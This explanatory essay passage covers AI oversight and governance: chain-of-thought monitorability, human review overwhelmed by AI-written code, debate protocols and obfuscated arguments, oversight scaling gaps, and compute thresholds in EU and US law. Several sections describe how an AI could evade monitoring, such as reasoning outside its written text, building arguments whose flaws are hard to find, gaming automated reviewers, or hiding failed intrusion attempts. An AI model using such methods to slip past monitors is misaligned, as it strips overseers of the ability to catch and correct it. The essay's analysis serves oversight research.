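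*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested looping more directly by running open models called Ouro at different loop depths on eight tasks. On most tasks, the length of the written text stayed fairly stable as the number of loops rose. Going from four loops to eight changed monitorability in some cases, but across 32 comparisons these changes did not correlate significantly with changes in text length. Thirty-two comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect, but the result is still a reason not to judge a model's openness by how much it writes, since a model can write as much as before while doing more of the important work outside the text.

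Length is a poor guide to how easy a model is to oversee for another reason. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A model that rambles for 50 pages may have excellent coverage but be hard to follow, while a terse model may be easy to follow but leave out necessary steps.

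### Should developers keep models wordy?

In the discussion of Dhoot's results, one commenter suggested that it would be safer to keep models the same size and let them reason for longer than to build larger models that can think complex thoughts in a single pass. This would limit how complex each step can be and make up for it with more steps. The commenter also wondered whether a model could reach any level of intelligence that way. It probably couldn't if some insights are too large to fit in any single step, but nobody knows where that limit lies.

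Commercial pressure works against the proposal. Every written token uses inference compute and makes the customer wait, so developers have a reason to shorten the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments on models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because training had compressed it. Bakker and Anwar added a training stage that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output, and monitorability improved in all three cases. So a developer may be able to recover some of the monitorability lost to compression, though this reward may not help much with a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

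Evidence about models' control over their reasoning has also become less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should look like. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Both results may hold, since different kinds of training could have different effects, but the earlier one no longer supports the hope that further training will keep reasoning honest by default.

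*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that readable reasoning might depend on how developers happened to be training their models. It listed several ordinary practices that could make reasoning less readable. One was rewarding final answers for looking good, which could also affect the reasoning because the same parts of the network often produce both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release.

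### When there is too much to read

Even when work is perfectly legible, someone has to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

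The company roughly reached its target after ten months. AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by then, and the total number had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, that works out roughly as follows:

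| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Any human review | 89 | 211 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, even though people reviewed more than twice as many as before. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

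When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. Volume seems to explain the decline in review better than any special trust in machines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in a sample of 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter. AI-written changes typically had a lower review rate, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The difference was much larger for people who ran fleets of AI agents, whose review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, to below 30%.

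Some projects review very little. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

The missing reviews don't seem to have caused a sudden collapse in quality at He's company. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and the share of proposed changes that they accepted fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, and the researchers say their measures miss many defects and the slow decay of code that nobody understands. The evidence also comes from commercial software, where most flaws are accidental, and a rare deliberate flaw might not change the averages.

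Volume alone can raise the risk. Suppose a team can review 1,000 changes a month, one change in 1,000 is harmful, and a review catches half of the harmful ones. If the AI produces 1,000 changes a month, an average of 0.5 harmful changes get through each month. If it produces 10,000, the team can review only a tenth of them, and about 9.5 harmful changes get through. That is 19 times as many, even though each change is no more likely to be harmful.

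The volume doesn't have to come from an efficient AI, either. The company had no spending limits on its AI coding tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Some of the spending increase came from developers switching from another tool, whose cost the figures leave out, but the company clearly wasn't getting its extra output by using fewer resources.

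Useful work can overwhelm people too. Suppose an AI finds 5,000 real security flaws in widely used software and reports them all to its maintainers, who have time to fix only 200. The maintainers also have to spend some of their time deciding which flaws to fix first.

Automated review can scale with the volume of code, but it is an imperfect measure that a coding model could learn to satisfy, much like a flawed reward score.

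### Clumsy attempts are easier to catch

Inefficiency helps an overseer when each failed attempt might be noticed. Suppose an AI is trying to break into a computer, and each attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. An AI that needs 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of setting off at least one alarm, while one that needs five has about a 5% chance.

An AI's inefficiency helps its overseer when the AI needs a lot of real-world experience, not when it uses a lot of compute. An AI that thinks for a week and then succeeds on its second try uses a lot of compute but gives the overseer only two chances to catch it. GPT-6 Astra showed this pattern on ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer moves than a typical person but cost hundreds of dollars per game. An AI that can practise on a private copy of its target can also hide its failures. Needing many attempts therefore helps the overseer only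 if the AI has to make them on the real system, and if that system has alarms that someone answers.

A wasteful AI may also need a conspicuously large data centre, which bears on whether governments could find it.

### Using one AI to check another

If there is too much for people to read, AI systems can do some of the checking, but the checker may be less capable than the system it checks. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to address this. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one persuades the judge. They hoped that pointing out a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. People can't tell AlphaZero which move to make in Go, but they could train it to play far better than any person because anyone can check who has won. Debate is meant to produce an equally clear winner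 when the question is difficult.

The original theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation, so it left open whether an honest debater with a realistic amount of computation could win, or whether a dishonest one might have the advantage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed both questions.

Suppose a calculation has a million steps, and some of them call for human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract means what the client wanted. One debater states the final answer and describes the state of the calculation at its midpoint. The other says which half contains a mistake. The first debater then describes the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left, which the human judges. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so this takes about 20 rounds (2²⁰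 is a little over a million).

If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and an honest opponent that has done the calculation can identify which. If the answer is right, a dishonest opponent will end up disputing a correct step whichever half it picks, however much extra computation it uses.

Their theorem for the simplest case covers any calculation that takes T steps and needs S units of memory. Leaving out constant factors:

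honest debater's work = T × log T

judge's work = S × log T

number of human judgements = a constant, however large T is

For the million-step calculation, the honest debater does about 20 million steps, which is 20 times as many as the original calculation but still modest. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can work within realistic limits. The researchers extend the result, under further assumptions, to human judgements that vary when people answer the same question twice. They checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

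This is a striking result for a debate about efficiency, because it says that an enormous advantage in computation can be worthless. It also has demanding conditions:

- **The reasoning must break into steps that people can judge.** The models need to be able to write out an argument, perhaps a very long one, that careful people could in principle have checked in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation.
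- **The honest debater must be able to do the calculation.** If T is astronomically large, T × log T is no help.
- **The debaters must predict human judgement well.** The honest debater uses its knowledge of how people would answer at every step, and real people answer only a few of those questions.
- **Training must actually produce good debaters.** The theorem establishes that a winning honest strategy exists, but training could fail to find it.

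The first condition raises the problem of silent reasoning again. If a model recognises the right answer in one step but can't explain why, its opponent has no chain of steps to divide in half. An AI that does more reasoning per written step may therefore be harder to check in a debate as well as harder to read.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Real arguments often fail the second condition. As *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains, a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

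For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 2,048-bit RSA number is prime, and splits the claim into ten smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But narrowing down the error to smaller and smaller ranges would mean factoring the number, which would take an estimated trillion GPU-years. Here the honest debater could ask the judge to run the quick test. Most disputed questions have no such test, so the honest debater may only be able to insist that an argument is wrong somewhere, without saying where. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either, so lying takes very little effort.

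Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this version, one debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

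In the factoring example, the estimator can convey that one of the ten claims is probably false without finding which one. It could give each claim a 90% chance of being true, and a prover that doesn't know where the factor is would have no reliable way to improve on those odds.

The guarantee is weaker in two ways. An honest debater now needs about as much computation as its opponent, whereas the 2023 theorem allowed the opponent any amount. The conclusion must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn it. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 separate steps, and the estimator gives each one a 99.9% chance of being right. If it treats them as independent, the whole argument appears to have only about a 37% chance of being sound. An honest prover would need a more robust argument, such as one that reaches the same conclusion by several routes, and some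 true claims may not have one.

*How to Avoid Debate* instead extends proofs with a single prover to calculations that include outside judgements. That could remove the need to train two opponents, but it is still unclear whether real reasoning can take the required form.

### How large a gap can oversight survive?

Theorems describe ideal players, so it is worth asking how real models do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated both sides as chess players are rated. In such a system, the chance that the weaker side wins depends only on the difference in ratings:

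chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 100 points leaves the weaker side with a 36% chance of winning, 400 points with 9%, and 800 points with 1%. A gap in points represents a ratio, because every 400 points multiplies the stronger side's odds by ten. If the overseer and the system it oversees both improve by 300 points, their chances against each other stay the same.

In one model of oversight, a system's skill at a particular oversight game stays flat while the system is too weak to play, then rises with general ability, then levels off when further ability no longer helps. If skill at the game rises half as fast as general ability, an overseer that is 400 Elo points weaker in general ability is only 200 points weaker in the game, which raises its chance of winning from 9% to 24%.

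Engels and colleagues then considered a ladder of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fell further as the gap grew. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because they come from games with AI players and current models would score differently. But the same gap reduced success much less in debate than in the other games, so the method of oversight matters as well as the size of the gap.

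A general improvement in efficiency does not necessarily widen the gap between an agent and its monitor. If a company finds a method that makes its models twice as good for the same compute and uses it for both, the gap may hardly change. The danger comes when the company treats the two unequally, for example by spending $1,000 on the agent's work and $10 on checking it, or by releasing a new model while still using an old one to monitor it. Raising the monitor's budget can make up part of the difference, provided that checking the work is easier than doing it.

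The three kinds of oversight can also conflict. How easily people can follow a model's reasoning depends on how much the model can do per written step, so a company might choose small models that write everything down. But review depends on total output, and 10,000 such models writing 100 pages a day each would produce a million pages a day. If one person can read 300 pages a day, reading them all would take more than 3,000 people. The company would have to give most of the reading to other AI systems, and whether those systems caught anything would depend on how capable they were compared with the models they were reading.

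## Can limits on computing power contain the danger?

Governments can regulate anyone who uses enough computing power, rather than leave oversight to the companies that run AI systems. The usual rule sets a threshold for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and gives extra duties to developers whose models cross it. Lawmakers use the threshold as a stand-in for capability, so it works only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability.

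The EU's AI Act puts the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

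California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which put the state's RAISE Act in its present form, copies that definition almost word for word. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

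| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for most serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who proposes or makes changes | The Commission | A state department, yearly from 2027 | A state office, yearly from 2028 |

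In both states, a smaller company that crosses 10²⁶ FLOP still has to report serious incidents, but only large companies have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York originally defined large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. None of the three laws limits how much compute anyone may use, and crossing the threshold only adds obligations.

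### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can work out the size of a training run in advance:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of that speed actually used

Suppose a company has 20,000 GPUs that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that speed. The company can calculate before it starts that the run will reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 145 days, but nobody can test whether the model helps people make weapons until the model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this its main practical argument for compute thresholds, noting that they can trigger an audit before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that capability tests miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, whereas everyone can count compute the same way.

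California wrote these preferences into its law. SB 53 covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, so the law applies before the run finishes. When state officials review the definitions each year, they must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a developer reported its compute accurately or disclosed every run. A developer could also spread a run across several reporting boundaries, or use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model may need far less compute than its abilities suggest. California's definition doesn't mention the compute the larger model uses to generate the small model's training data.

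A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required companies that hosted large computing clusters to report them, which was a step towards outside checks. It covered clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough networks. At full speed, a cluster of that size does 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Buildings full of chips are much easier to find than an entry in a company's accounts, but a rule like this works only if dangerous training needs such buildings.

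### How a threshold decays

Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ rᵗ

Ho's best guess for r was 10, but estimates vary widely. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, three possible rates give:

| Years from now | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
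| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |

In the middle column, the computation needed for the capability falls below even the EU's lower threshold in a little over two years, and to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five. A group with 100 of the GPUs in the earlier example would need 79 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about four months to perform 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

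The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for small developers, because some of the largest savings that Gundlach and colleagues found appear mainly at large scale. But chips are also getting cheaper. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of an analysis by Toby Ord, estimates that efficiency gains and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training a GPT-4-level model about fourfold a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $100,000 after five years.

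The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold every year, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed to raise it to spare local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

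Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as developers' budgets grow. To catch every model that could, for instance, help a novice make a pathogen, regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improve, and it would eventually cover thousands of developers. California's legislators chose the first purpose, but they acknowledged in the law's findings that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this might require another law.

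The EU's definition of capability has the same ambiguity. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If "most advanced" means the most advanced at the current time, a model with the same abilities that worried regulators in 2023 no longer qualifies, although it can do just as much harm.

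The European Commission can at least designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do so for ESM3, a biology model that took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The law also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.

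### More developers reach a given level, and the leaders go further

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets each developer get more from its existing budget. For regulators, the access effect means threshold decay, as developers become able to reach that level of performance with less compute than a fixed threshold.

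Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement falls threefold a year, and three developers have fixed budgets:

| Developer's budget | Years until it can reach the capability | What its budget is worth after five years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.6 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 10²⁵ | 2.7 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁴ | 4.8 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

The middle column shows the access effect and the last column shows the performance effect. By the time the smallest developer gets the dangerous capability, the largest is far beyond it. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover new dangers first. They want those companies to test for dangers and share the results, and governments to prepare defences in the time before smaller developers catch up. In this example, if someone finds that the leading model enables a new kind of cyberattack, they have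 about two years to fix the vulnerable software before the next developer catches up.

Recent estimates suggest that the interval is much shorter. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a good guide to it because a person who has the weights needs no training compute. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, Epoch AI had estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cybersecurity was twice as long as Raschka's three-month figure.

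These estimates measure different things. Raschka used scores from a general index of benchmarks, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity, where an open model may lag even if it does well on popular tests. The estimates were also made seven weeks apart, long enough for a new release to change the answer. Both compare models that the public can use, but leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, so the gap between what exists and what anyone can download is longer than either figure. Defenders can use that extra time only if the companies share their findings with them.

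A lag of a few months also shows that the table's fixed budgets are unrealistic. Followers increase their spending too and copy published methods, and they may learn from the leaders' outputs. If the leaders' effective compute grows about 12-fold a year (4.1-fold from spending and threefold from methods), a follower three months behind has more than half as much.

### Compute spent after training

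All three laws count training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such rules, found that none attaches an obligation to inference compute. This omission mattered little when models answered at once, but developers now get much of their progress from running models for longer before they answer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) concludes that the effect on regulation depends on whether companies spend the extra inference compute when customers use the model or while training it.

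The first version of his analysis has a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × extra orders of inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute has an effective training exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It would beat many models above the American thresholds, while its own training compute would stay below the European one. The exchange rate between inference and training compute is uncertain. In Ord's later version, using ten times as much inference compute is equivalent to using three to ten times as much pre-training compute, so the same model would perform like one trained with anywhere from 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The low end of that range is just below the American thresholds.

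Nobody could afford to run every query that way, but a person with one important question could. Ord gives rough figures for a GPT-4-level model of 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer. Counting one operation per parameter per token, as he does:

training: 10¹² × 10¹³ = 10²⁵

one ordinary answer: 10¹² × 10³ = 10¹⁵

one answer with 100,000 times the compute: 10²⁰

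That last answer costs a hundred-thousandth as much as training the model did. An attacker who needs only one working recipe can pay that, even though a company can't offer such answers to a billion customers. So a small developer could match a much larger one's capability on a few tasks without matching it in general.

If most of the growth in compute goes into deployment, some dangers get smaller. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, Karnofsky's enormous population of AI workers would start out a hundred times smaller on the same chips. The first AI systems to match human ability might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and officials time to study them. Stolen or downloaded weights would also be less useful to anyone who wanted to run them on a large scale. Other dangers get worse, because companies can spread inference over many ordinary data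 centres. Governments that watch only the largest sites will miss more of it, and export controls on chips will probably be less effective.

Ord's case changes if companies use the inference compute during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its network suggested moves, a search program ran the network thousands of times per move to look ahead, and the network then learned to predict the moves chosen with search. This made the network stronger, which in turn improved the next round of searching. Within 36 hours, it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had a chess-style rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The rating without search is professional level, and playing that way takes a tiny fraction of the computing power.

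A language model that improved like this could end up both capable and cheap to run. The compute would count towards the legal threshold, because the developer uses it in training. But Ord points out that the EU's duties apply only when a company puts the model on the European market, so a company could go through many rounds before outsiders knew. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Ord wasn't sure the method would work for language models, and in 2025 he saw no sign that a company had succeeded with it.

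In the first version, he titled the relevant part "Breaking the strategy of AI governance via compute thresholds". Eight months later, he had changed "breaking" to "complicate", and the milder word seems right. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of compute to train. Many ways of using more inference also stop helping at some point, although OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much inference as the company's smallest reasoning model.

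Lawmakers could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, though by now that would cover a great many models. They could also count the compute a model uses after release, but then the same file would be regulated on some computers and not on others.

### A test covers only the budget it used

Ord also suggests relying more on tests of what models can do, run with large inference budgets. With a small budget, a low score may mean only that the testers stopped early. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum, without any retraining. A law covering models that score above 50% would have applied to Astra if it was tested at maximum effort, but not at medium.

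Repeated attempts cause the same problem. Suppose a model can plan a working cyberattack once in every 1,000 tries. Testers who give it 20 tries will see no success 98% of the time, and may report that the model can't do it. After 20 failures, they can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below about 14%. An attacker who gives the model 5,000 tries, and can tell which plan works, will succeed more than 99% of the time.

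A better report would give scores at several budgets, so that readers could see whether scores were still rising as the budget grew. For most dangerous tasks, the official would then have to guess how much a determined attacker might spend and how effectively next year's software will let the attacker use that money. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. That helps only with models the law already covers, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to do this unless the Commission designates its model.

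### Banning dangerous traits

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would restrict AI based on capability rather than compute. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

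The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Any one of these traits is enough to ban a system, and the ban covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying it, even inside a company.

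A rule like this doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. An automated AI researcher trained with 10²² FLOP would be as illegal as one trained with 10²⁷. The definition of superintelligence also covers systems that people "can easily" modify to reach the banned level. That might include a model that needs only more computing power at inference, though a court would have to decide whether providing it counts as a modification.

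Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the best-developed objection. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies use now, and reckless violations could be crimes as well as deliberate ones. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is also hard to apply. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling meets that standard.

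Sanders and Casar could reply that the bill is meant to stop current development, since it would pause advanced AI anyway. This fairly answers the charge that they didn't notice whom they were banning, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know in advance whether a project is legal. Testers can find a trait only after the system has been built, and only if their budget is large enough. Compute thresholds are worse at identifying danger but can apply before training starts. Thresholds and tests work better together, with developers above a compute threshold required to run tests and the next steps based on the results.

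### Limiting research as well as chips

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes slowing the decay of compute limits. The draft treaty, which MIRI hopes the United States and China will lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more efficient or the limits harder to enforce.

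The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of full speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The research restrictions keep the training limit useful. At the present rate of improvement, say threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a 10²⁴ cap in about 4.2 years. Restrictions that slowed the rate to 1.5-fold, without stopping research altogether, would extend that to more than 11 years.

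A cap on compute might by itself slow research, because nobody could test the improvements that appear only in very large models. It would do less to slow work on data, because small experiments with training text, like Patel and Han's, fit easily under the cap. A person can also improve a data set on a laptop, which inspectors would not find by counting chips.

Steven Byrnes thinks that rules about data centres would help little. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that, if he is right that a brain-like AI could train on one gaming GPU, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could build a superintelligence once the method was known. He considers it "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where every giant data centre is and what code it is running. The same goes for the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop the building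 of new data centres until Congress has passed AI safeguards, since it would leave every existing GPU where it is.

MIRI's cap on compute wouldn't stop Byrnes's AI either. He estimates that it would take about 10²² FLOP, which 16 unregistered H100s could perform in 18 days. Only the research restrictions could prevent it, and Byrnes thinks they are hopeless. The researchers he worries about play with toy models and publish their results online, and he calls regulating that "a hell of an ask". He also fears that campaigns against large language models help these researchers, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

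The strongest reply to Byrnes is that he may be wrong about which method will produce the first dangerous system. Language models have come much further in mathematics than he expected, and they need large data centres. If the first dangerous system is a language model, rules about those data centres would apply to the companies that matter most. Researchers who want to publish also leave evidence of their work, and governments have controlled some published research before, notably in nuclear physics. A restriction that only made the work harder to fund and share might delay it by years, even if a few people continued in private.

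Chips would still matter in Byrnes's scenario, because he expects the world to already have enough of them for an AI to run hundreds of millions of copies of itself. A country that had limited its stock to a hundredth of those chips would face millions of copies, and it could switch off more of them if it knew where the machines were.
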